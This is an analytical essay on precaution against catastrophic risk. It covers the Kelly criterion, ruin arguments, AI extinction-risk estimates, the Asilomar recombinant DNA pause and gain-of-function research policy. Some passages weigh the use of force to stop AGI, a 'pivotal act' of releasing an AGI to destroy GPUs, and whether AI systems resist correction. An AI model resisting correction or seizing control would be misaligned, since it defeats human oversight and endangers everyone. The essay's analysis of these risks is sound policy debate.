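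The title refers to the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of your money to stake on a favourable bet when you expect to bet many times. It picks the stake that makes your money grow fastest in the long run. Suppose that you have a 60 per cent chance of winning at even odds, so that each bet either doubles your stake or loses it. If you stake a fraction *f* of your money, a win multiplies the total by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The average growth rate per bet is then

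0.6 log(1 + *f*) + 0.4 log(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* is 0.2. At even odds the answer is always the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 60 minus 40, or 20 per cent.

Say you start with $100 and make ten even-money bets, each with a 60 per cent chance of winning. On average, you win six. If you win six and stake 20 per cent of your money each time, you finish with about $122. If you stake 40 per cent, you finish with about $98, although every bet was in your favour. If you stake everything, you have to win all ten, which has a 0.6^10, or 0.6 per cent, chance of happening and would leave you with $102,400. That payoff is large enough to give staking everything the highest expected result, $619, but in the other 99.4 per cent of cases you lose everything and can't bet again.

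Alexander imagines people trying ten inventions like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly. Some people die in accidents, and everyone else enjoys the inventions that worked. If people try ten inventions like AI at the same odds, humanity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving them all. So even if Aaronson is right about nuclear power, that isn't a reason to be relaxed about AI.

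The conclusion depends heavily on the 50 per cent figure, which Alexander assumes. If each invention had a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, humanity would survive ten of them about 90 per cent of the time. The Kelly criterion suits a gambler for whom each doubling of their money is worth the same, but it isn't a general law of rational choice. A gambler who valued every dollar equally ought to stake everything and accept almost certain ruin, though few people would want to treat humanity's survival that way.

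Whether AI is a single bet is also debatable. Building it is more like a series of small bets if Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are right that people can correct problems along the way, but it risks everything at once if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there is only one try.

A more serious objection is that refusing a technology also carries a large risk. Baum (2014) calls this the great downside dilemma: people can use a technology that might end civilization, or they can do without it and live with the problems it would have relieved. His examples include AGI and stratospheric geoengineering, a proposed response to global warming. A safe AGI might prevent some other threats to civilization. Suppose that ten years of research would lower the risk from AGI from 10 per cent to 8, and that the threats a safe AGI would remove add up to 0.1 per cent a year. Waiting ten years would then add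 about one percentage point of risk from those threats and remove two points of risk from AGI. If those threats came to 0.5 per cent a year, waiting would add about five points and would be a mistake.

Still, people can usually reverse a decision not to build AGI, whereas extinction is irreversible. This is a reason to prefer delay over a permanent ban, and to prefer a ban that governments can lift over an act that prevents anyone from ever building AGI.

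### Reactors and modified maize

Alexander separates inventions whose failures people survive from the rest, but he doesn't say how to tell them apart beforehand. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose a test in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that people should guard against serious harm without waiting for scientific proof that it will occur. Critics complain that it can be used to oppose any technology. Taleb and colleagues would apply it only where there is a risk of ruin, a loss from which a whole system cannot recover. When harm stays local, they would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

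They give two reasons for treating ruin separately. First, people repeat their gambles. If a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin looks reasonable once, it will look reasonable the next time too. After 10,000 such gambles the chance of ruin is 63 per cent, and after 50,000 it is over 99 per cent. Second, they measure harm by how long the destruction lasts, which makes ruin infinitely bad because it lasts for ever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is still infinity, so no finite benefit can outweigh the risk.

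Taleb and colleagues' test is whether harm could spread through a connected system. In a thin-tailed domain, no single event adds much to the total, as no single day accounts for most of a year's heart attacks. In a fat-tailed domain, one event can outweigh all the others together, as one pandemic can. They argue that connecting the parts of a system makes its tails fatter, citing the banks in the 2008 crash. Analysts can work out whether harm would spread without knowing exactly what form it would take, which matters because evidence of ruin would come too late to act on.

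Nuclear energy passes the test. A meltdown can do great damage, but researchers have studied the risks extensively, and the damage is far from global. The exemption covers only small amounts, and Taleb and colleagues would invoke the principle if the world used nuclear energy on a very large scale.

Taleb and colleagues argue that genetically modified crops could do harm without a limit. The crops can cross with wild plants, and nobody can then recall the genes. By 2014 almost 90 per cent of American maize and 94 per cent of American soybeans were genetically modified, so nearly everyone is exposed. Farmers plant the same crop over huge areas. A harmful change from traditional breeding tends to die out locally, but engineers can put a new gene into much of the world's food within a few years. Taleb and colleagues therefore want severe limits on these crops. They reject the argument that the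 crops would relieve hunger, comparing it to advising poor people to play Russian roulette for money.

Read defended this way of thinking with David Burnham in *Risky Business*, after the Supreme Court of the Philippines relied on the precautionary principle to rule against genetically modified crops. The court set its ruling aside in 2016 because the field trials had already ended. People have grown and eaten such crops for about three decades without anything resembling ruin.

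Taleb and colleagues reply that thirty years without disaster can't rule out a small yearly risk, just as one player's survival doesn't make Russian roulette safe. This is correct, but by that standard they could not clear any new crop without a very long history of use, which their limits would prevent it from acquiring.

The criterion does give the wrong result here, because the paper's argument skips a step. The paper shows that modified genes can spread widely and cannot be recalled, but not how they would then bring down civilization. If every roadside weed acquired a gene for resisting weedkiller, the change would be worldwide and irreversible, but it would mostly be a nuisance to farmers. The distinction between ruin and local harm is still a good one, but applying it requires evidence that the harm would be severe as well as widespread.

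AGI would fail the test as easily as maize does, since software spreads over networks that connect nearly everything. But this gives little support to the case for force. Taleb and colleagues call it dangerous to prevent harm by intervening further, because the side effects are likely to include the risks people wanted to avoid. They would rather remove the threatening activity than add something new to the system. A company follows this advice when it closes its own laboratory, but releasing an AGI to destroy the world's GPUs would be about as large an addition as anyone could make.

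### When the precaution could be catastrophic too

If a tiny chance of ruin outweighs everything, it also outweighs the case for any precaution that carries such a chance. The philosopher Neil Manson made this objection in a 2002 paper, and *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) builds on his work. Manson divides any precautionary rule into a kind of damage, a standard of knowledge and a remedy. The rule he calls the catastrophe principle combines the worst damage with the lowest standard of knowledge, so people must take the precaution if, for all anyone knows, an activity might cause a catastrophe.

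Manson compares the catastrophe principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that the mere possibility of eternal suffering is reason enough to believe in God. Critics of the wager reply that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason. Likewise, a precaution could always end in catastrophe itself, so the catastrophe principle rules out both the activity and the precaution.

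The possibility that forcibly stopping AGI would itself cause extinction is not far-fetched. Yudkowsky accepts some risk of nuclear war in order to destroy a forbidden cluster, and the usual pivotal act requires someone to run an AGI. If every possible extinction counts as infinitely bad, then acting and not acting are both infinitely bad, and we can choose between them only by comparing probabilities, which calling the loss infinite was supposed to make unnecessary.

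A rule that requires more than bare possibility escapes the objection, but Turner and Hartzell point out that it is hard to say how much more. If the standard of evidence is too low, everything counts as a threat, and if it is too high, the rule no longer covers the uncertain cases it was meant for. They also complain that a widely used version of the principle does not specify who must bear the burden of precaution. This matters more when the precaution is force, because much of the burden falls on people who may not believe in the danger.

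The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes two standards for deciding when a threat calls for precaution. David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that the threat is plausible, such as an analogy, a precedent or a good explanation of how it would come about. A plausible threat can still be very improbable. Stephen Gardiner adapts conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. He says people should avoid the worst outcome if they have no reliable probabilities, could not accept that outcome, care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and face a realistic threat. Extinction by AGI probably meets Resnik's standard. It may not meet Gardiner's, because almost everyone cares more than a little about what a safe AGI could do.

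The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, also recommends precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected cost of a truly catastrophic loss, that politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and that in some cases nobody can assign probabilities. His position is narrower than Manson's catastrophe principle. In *Maximin* (2020), he discusses the rule of choosing whichever option has the least bad worst case. He calls it a terrible idea for regulation in general and finds it attractive only under certain conditions, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

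He returns to the subject in *‘We simply do not know’*, where he says the earlier examples of modified crops and nuclear power "look badly out of date". He writes that eliminating the worst that AI could do would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

When nobody knows the probabilities, Sunstein suggests looking at the range of possible results. A regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This method fails if the harm could be anything from nothing to human extinction. So for AGI, people need at least a rough range for the probability of extinction.

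### What the estimates for AI supply

The ruin premise needs an explanation of how one failure would spread from a single laboratory to the whole world, and why people could neither stop it nor rebuild afterwards. Numerical estimates of the risk aren't useful without one. The case against genetically modified crops lacked such an explanation. The explanation should also have independent evidence behind it, as when biologists argue from how immune systems work that mirror-image bacteria could infect many species. For AGI, the most useful evidence would come from experiments on whether AI systems resist correction, and whether they get better at resisting as they become more capable.

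Force can be justified even if the probability of extinction is far below 1. With the invented figures used earlier, which include forgone benefits, force only had to cut that probability by more than 0.75 percentage points. Estimates of the risk from AI fall on both sides of that threshold.

Aguirre overstates the agreement among the people building AI when he writes that the risk is not even controversial among them. He cites a 2023 statement that AI could cause extinction, signed by the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. But the statement gives no probability, and the founders of Mechanize, another AI company, dispute the danger.

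Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. Months of argument hardly changed either group's estimates. In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction.

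If the superforecasters are right, force would not be justified under the invented figures for the harm it would do, because even removing the entire risk would cut it by only 0.38 percentage points. If the risk is 3 per cent, force would have to remove a quarter of it on top of what milder measures could remove. If the risk is 5 per cent, force would have to remove about a seventh.

The choice between these figures therefore matters a great deal, and past forecasts are a weak basis for making it. The tournament took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both groups thought it very unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but AI reached it in July 2025. The groups may not have underestimated danger just because they underestimated progress, but their error is a reason not to rely on the 0.38 figure.

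None of these figures directly measures belief in the ruin premise. Someone who accepts it, and is sure that an uncontrolled AGI would kill everyone, may still put the risk at 1 per cent because they expect companies to be careful and governments to step in. Someone who rejects it may put the risk at 10 per cent because they expect an AGI to escape control but think it would probably do only limited damage.

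## Recombinant DNA: a voluntary pause that was later relaxed

Molecular biologists working with recombinant DNA in the early 1970s also had to decide how to handle a danger with no past record. A bacterium that takes in spliced genes from another organism copies them every time it divides, and may also make the proteins they code for.

Most laboratories did this work in *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Biologists feared that an altered strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance, make a toxin such as botulinum, or start an epidemic of cancer.

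### From one cancelled experiment to Asilomar

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had joined bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in animals. The natural next step was to put the result into *E. coli*. A colleague, Robert Pollack, phoned to ask whether he realised how dangerous that would be. Berg was annoyed, but he gave up the experiment after talking to other scientists, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for MIRI of what the episode might teach people worried about AI.

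Berg's decision did not bind anyone else. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms, and other laboratories began asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of these laboratories were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins that their strain lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories of the Berg letter, as it was soon known, admitted that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risk and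 that some worthwhile experiments would be lost. No law backed the request and many scientists protested, but by all accounts everyone complied.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with some lawyers and 16 journalists. On the last evening, a law professor explained what might happen to scientists if their work harmed somebody. His talk frightened the audience, who voted overwhelmingly for a set of recommendations the next day.

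The scientists agreed that most of the research should go ahead under containment that matched its estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, described four levels of containment. At the lowest, people wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks, showered on the way out, and filtered or burned the exhaust air. The riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that could barely grow outside a laboratory. The scientists deferred a few experiments, including any with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous germs. They expected to begin with strict rules and relax them if the risks proved smaller than they suspected.

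### Guidelines, a city council and the relaxation

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, EK2 required a strain so weak that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required confirming this by feeding the bacteria to animals. The guidelines bound only scientists with NIH funding, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily. In Europe, scientific advisers compared the American guidelines with a British set and left each country to choose, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

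The guidelines did not satisfy everyone in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned of a creation that would destroy its creator. In July 1976 the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also appointed a board of citizens, which heard 75 hours of testimony. The board unanimously concluded that the work could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

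The Cambridge city council passed its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) in February 1977 by nine votes to none. It banned recombinant DNA research that needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratory.

Members of Congress introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978, including one for a total moratorium pending a risk assessment, but none became law. Opponents also brought two lawsuits, one to stop all the research and the other to block an experiment intended to measure its risks. If the second had succeeded, it would have prolonged fear of the research by preventing anyone from testing whether that fear was justified.

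By then specialists were already becoming less afraid. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, scientists reviewed what they knew about the bacteria. K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, does not settle in a healthy gut, and experts on infection thought that adding a piece of DNA was very unlikely to make it cause an epidemic. Unaltered bacteria generally outcompeted altered ones. Evidence was also growing that DNA moves between species in nature, so the new combinations were less novel than they had seemed. Hundreds of research projects had produced no sign of harm.

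Some of this reassurance had been available earlier. Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH, regretted in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists had not consulted experts on infection before they wrote the rules. The guidelines hardly changed for about two and a half years while the science advanced.

A looser version of the NIH guidelines took effect in January 1979. The NIH lowered the requirements twice in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted research with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). The technology later yielded human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops. By the 1990s, good high schools were teaching recombinant DNA experiments.

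### The premises as they looked in 1974

In 1974 the spread premise was at least as plausible for recombinant DNA as it is for AGI. Anyone could buy the enzymes, and Berg later said the work could have been a school science project. It required nothing as scarce as an advanced AI chip.

The ruin premise was much less secure. The Berg letter mentioned cancer and other diseases, but not the end of civilization. A few people imagined something worse. Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist, thought there was a minute chance of catastrophe if new species acquired the genes for taking nitrogen from the air and upset the chemistry that other life depends on. He considered a few thousand extra deaths from cancer less important than that risk. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, recalls the geneticist Sydney Brenner's warning that accidents in this field, unlike car crashes,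 could copy themselves and be contagious. The harm might have been unbounded, but nobody had shown that civilization could not recover from it.

It was unclear whether defences would keep up with new germs. Quarantine and hospital care would probably have helped, as they do against existing germs, but one of the main fears was that antibiotics would stop working.

Berg's own restraint did not stop other laboratories from planning the same work, which gives the last-resort premise some support. But one scientist's decision is a poor test of what a profession can agree to do, and nobody had yet tried a general moratorium. The National Library of Medicine calls the one that followed the first in the history of science.

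The enforcer premise was the weakest, because a government would have had to police every laboratory that had bacteria and a few enzymes, including those in the Soviet Union, which had nuclear weapons.

So someone who accepted the proliferation argument would not have had to call for force in 1974. They could have agreed that the capability would spread, left open whether it could cause ruin, and still insisted on trying milder measures first. This is a good answer to critics who cite gene splicing, and it doesn't rely on hindsight. But anyone who gives it has to explain why milder measures are already hopeless for AGI, when states have not yet tried a treaty like the one MIRI drafted.

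### A pause that buys information

A pause makes most sense when people don't know whether a danger is real but can find out. Let *q* be the chance that a technique is dangerous, *L* the loss from using it freely if it is, *B* the benefits that a permanent ban would forgo, and *C* the cost of pausing to run tests. Let *f* be the chance that the tests fail if the technique is dangerous, either because the danger escapes during them or because they wrongly find it safe. The expected costs are then

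- *qL* for carrying on,
- *B* for a permanent ban, and
- *C* + *q*[(1 − *f*)*B* + *fL*] for pausing, testing, and banning the technique only if the tests find it dangerous.

With invented values of 5 per cent for *q*, 1,000 for *L*, 100 for *B* and 2 for *C*, the expected loss is 50 from carrying on and 100 from a permanent ban. It is 7 from a pause with perfect tests, and 11.5 if the tests fail a tenth of the time. This assumes that everyone joins the pause and that the tests never wrongly identify a safe technique as dangerous. Biologists in 1974 did not have such numbers, but they were in roughly this position. They expected large benefits, had little evidence of danger, and knew of experiments that could provide more evidence.

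### A false alarm or a cheap precaution

Some people take Asilomar as evidence that fear misleads. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the Berg letter but soon turned against any regulation of the research. Francis Black of Yale had already objected at a 1973 meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses that safety measures would reduce the number of research grants and delay the control of cancer, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts.

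Others regard the episode as a precaution that worked. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) call it a remarkable success story, though they also think the fears were greatly overstated. These judgements are compatible because a small chance of a large loss can justify a precaution that later turns out to be unnecessary. Grace points out that many of the scientists never thought disaster was more likely than not.

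The pause itself was certainly a small burden, since it covered a few kinds of experiment for about seven months. The rules that followed were more burdensome, and Fredrickson wrote of "dangerous overreaction" to the scientists' original caution. He still thought scientists should respond to the next uncertain risk in the same way.

The precaution is harder to call a success, because there was little danger for it to avert. The weakened bacteria were hardier than their makers believed. Grace imagines a germ that escapes once a month until better procedures halve the chance. The procedures halve the problem if the germ causes stomach aches, but gain only about a month if it destroys civilization. She also doubts that the scientists would have shut down much of their field over a moderate risk without strong evidence, since they wanted to continue their experiments and keep outsiders from regulating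 them. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists will accept a short pause, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a permanent halt.

### Weapons, the public and the 2025 meeting

The organizers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Berg later explained that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), complained that the meeting had dealt with "the means, not the ends".

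The omission of weapons was serious. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. In June 1982 the NIH's advisory committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons, because a 1972 international convention already prohibited biological weapons, but that convention has no verification system. The Soviet programme is the best support this history offers for the last-resort premise, because a voluntary pause that can restrain people who share the fear of an accident can't restrain a state that wants a dangerous technology and is willing to lie about it.

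Critics also objected that a small group of scientists had decided matters that could affect everyone. The objection is fair, but the public might not have chosen differently. The citizens of Cambridge listened to both sides for months and came to almost the same conclusion as the scientists.

In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. They reached no single conclusion but published 27 "entreaties", each backed by at least a tenth of the participants, on subjects that included biological weapons, AI in biotechnology and mirror-image life. They hardly discussed research that makes viruses more dangerous. An open statement published in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) disputed the meeting's democratic legitimacy.

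One theme was organisms meant for release, such as crops and microbes that clean up pollution. An organizer of those discussions writes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the 1975 approach largely equated safety with physical containment, which does not help with organisms that are meant to be released.

### Whether AGI allows safe trials

Containment nevertheless allowed biologists to learn that they had been too afraid. According to *Trust in Science*, nobody could study the danger without creating some of the organisms that might be dangerous. Biologists therefore worked with weakened bacteria behind barriers. The results were informative because they tested the strain most laboratories used, and a bacterium can't behave differently just because somebody is testing it.

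People disagree about whether anything similar is possible for AGI. If there is only one try, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, safe trials of weaker systems can't show that the first dangerous one will be safe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu expect many chances to correct problems. Grace judged in 2015 that recombinant DNA and AGI might both be too dangerous for people to learn from their mistakes, and she found no strong example of a safer way to get feedback on either. Her judgement seems too pessimistic for recombinant DNA, since the weakened strains provided a safer way to get feedback.

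In the calculation above, this is a dispute about *f*, the chance that the tests fail. It matters more as the possible loss grows. If *L* is 100,000 instead of 1,000 and the other values stay the same, the expected loss from a pause whose tests fail 2 per cent of the time is about 107, slightly worse than a permanent ban. It would then be better to prolong the pause until someone devised safer tests, but that could take far longer than seven months. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that even an agreement like the one at Asilomar would be harder to reach now, because competition and commercial pressure have increased.

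## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The biologists who met at Asilomar feared creating a dangerous germ by accident. Some virologists have since deliberately made dangerous viruses spread more easily, to learn how this might happen in nature. A defender of the proliferation argument could answer that the world ought to stop this work, even though critics expect older technologies to be awkward cases for the argument. Many scientists also think the work should stop, and the American government adopted that position in July 2026.

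### What counts as gain of function

A gain of function is any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger property. For example, a strain of influenza that gains the ability to grow unusually well in eggs helps manufacturers produce vaccine and threatens no one. The dispute is about a much smaller class of experiments, in which scientists alter a germ so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. Most virologists never do this. They sequence viruses found in patients or animals, study how those viruses enter cells, and test drugs and vaccines against them. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), the loose term "gain of function" complicated American policy and public debate for a decade.

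The US Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, adopted narrower criteria in 2017. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* gives the department's definition of a potential pandemic pathogen as a germ that would probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and would probably make many of them seriously ill or kill them. Such a pathogen is "enhanced" if it resulted from somebody increasing a germ's transmissibility or virulence. Germs that circulate in nature do not count as enhanced, however dangerous they are.

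### From two ferret studies to a funding ban

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass easily between people. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Their laboratories each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers usually use in place of people to study flu transmission.

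When the two groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, American officials consulted a federal advisory board on biosecurity. The board first recommended leaving out details that could help somebody misuse the work. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that nobody had held back publicly funded results for this reason before, once scientists had submitted them. In March 2012 the board voted to recommend publishing both revised papers in full, unanimously for one and 12 to 6 for the other.

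Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had meanwhile agreed to stop such work on H5N1 for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The leading flu researchers had already finished their experiments when they agreed to pause, unlike the biologists before Asilomar, who had put theirs off.

In 2013 the health department set seven conditions for funding this kind of research on H5N1. The first, which Epstein considers the most important and calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, is that the virus must be one that could arise through natural evolution. A virus that would never arise in nature could threaten people only by getting out of the laboratory that made it.

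Accidents in 2014 made the government more cautious. Federal laboratories shipped live anthrax that was supposed to be dead, found vials of smallpox that they should have removed or destroyed 35 years earlier, and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. None of the accidents involved an enhanced pathogen, but these laboratories ought to have had some of the best safety procedures in the country. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged colleagues to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until somebody had measured the risks and benefits and compared safer methods. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely.

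In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. Agencies could exempt urgently necessary work. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing each proposal at the department level, above the agency that would fund it.

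COVID-19 reopened the question. In May 2024 the White House announced broader rules, partly because of American-funded studies in Wuhan that manipulated bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of government policy on this research, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the New York Times that he would give the rules an A minus. Epstein is less satisfied because the government dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle.

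In May 2025, the month the 2024 rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement. His executive order also ended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, and suspended current experiments until a permanent policy was ready, according to Reason (2025).

The United States Government (2026) issued that policy on 20 July 2026. Federal agencies may no longer fund research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review any project that might come close to meeting these criteria. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The policy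 does not prohibit purely computational work, or research that an American company pays for itself. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research by Americans would require Congress to act.

Much still depends on how the agencies interpret the ban. They had 120 days to issue guidance, although another passage of the policy allows 180. In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still described flagged projects as paused until the NIH set out its requirements. Lipsitch thinks the policy could be anything from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

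### What the research is for

Defenders of the ferret studies say the research was a form of early warning. If health officials know which mutations help bird flu spread among mammals, they can look for those mutations in poultry samples and start work on a vaccine before an epidemic begins. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* describes this as the purpose of both studies. Scientists for Science added that nobody can predict the benefits of basic research well enough to weigh them accurately against the risks.

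That last point is true, but it supports caution about as well as it supports the research, since nobody can predict the harm accurately either. The argument from surveillance is better, but a virus may become transmissible through mutations that nobody has studied, and officials can find the known ones only if somebody is taking samples in the right place. The argument from vaccines has become weaker, because in January 2020 vaccine makers designed their first COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, without needing an enhanced version of the virus.

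Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, apply to such experiments the Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for medical experiments drawn up after the Second World War. The code permits a risk to human life only if the humanitarian benefits are large enough and safer methods could not achieve them. They argue that safer methods exist. The test is demanding because it rules out even a useful experiment if scientists could learn as much from a safer one.

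Restrictions can also stop research that has little to do with pandemics. The 2025 order led to the suspension of 40 projects, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. In October 2026 the NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, although finding a virus does not enhance it. Researchers consider this restriction at odds with the network's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that restrictions on AI would keep growing in this way.

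CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports a broader complaint from the American Society for Microbiology that the 2026 policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of the society's officers would rather have the government spend money on safer buildings and better training. How much that would help depends on how often laboratories fail.

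### Once in a thousand years or once in 33 billion

In 2014, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, estimated the chance that a laboratory would cause a pandemic in a given year. They used American records of four infections among staff in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years of work on dangerous germs at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. That is about a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection for each laboratory per year. From models of epidemics, they took a 5 to 60 per cent chance that a worker infected with a transmissible flu would start an outbreak that nobody could contain. Multiplying the two gives a chance of between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent that a laboratory will cause a pandemic in a given year.

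They then estimated how many people would catch the virus and how many of those would die. H5N1 kills a large share of known patients, but a version that spreads between people might be much milder. They calculated an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The upper figure corresponds to a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 1.4 billion people.

In a 2015 reply, Fouchier estimated that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply.

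This gap comes from different estimates of the chance of an infection and the chance that it spreads. The deadliness of the virus doesn't affect the gap, because both sides were estimating how often a pandemic would start. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average record of many laboratories. Fouchier objected that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, and that his staff had protections that most of those laboratories lacked, including sealed cabinets, vaccination, antiviral drugs and quarantine after an exposure. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each protection.

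Six safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail only once in a million times if their failures are independent. Often they aren't, because one problem can weaken several safeguards at once. A laboratory short of money may train its staff badly, neglect its equipment and report an accident late, all in the same year. Nobody has watched any laboratory long enough to confirm a figure like Fouchier's, and the accidents of 2014 happened in places that also had several layers of protection.

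Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is cruder but more believable, because it is based on real accidents. Still, four infections are a very small sample, and all came from laboratories doing different work. The true risk at a careful flu laboratory could easily be ten or a hundred times lower than their estimate, but three million times lower seems implausible.

Fouchier's estimate also covers only his own laboratory in Rotterdam. Even if it is right, the world's risk depends mostly on the least careful laboratory. If nineteen laboratories were as safe as he believes his is, and a twentieth had a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, their combined risk would be about 0.1 per cent a year. If ten laboratories each had a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years would be about 10 per cent. At 0.01 per cent a year each, it would be about 1 per cent.

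### What 1977 and COVID-19 can show

An influenza virus that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977 and then spread around the world. It was almost identical to strains from about 1950. A flu virus that passes from person to person for 27 years accumulates many mutations, so somebody had almost certainly kept this one in a freezer. Most people who fell ill were under about 26, because older people had been exposed to the virus before and were immune. One common estimate is that it killed 700,000 people.

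It is not clear how the virus got out. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall examined the evidence in 2015 and thought that a vaccine trial had probably gone wrong, perhaps because the makers had not weakened the virus enough. They considered an ordinary laboratory accident less likely. In either case, people working with a virus seem to have caused a pandemic, so it is very hard to argue that this is practically impossible. But nobody had enhanced this virus, so the episode is weak evidence about how often gain-of-function laboratories have accidents. It is better evidence for the second half of Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation, the chance that a transmissible flu spreads once it is out.

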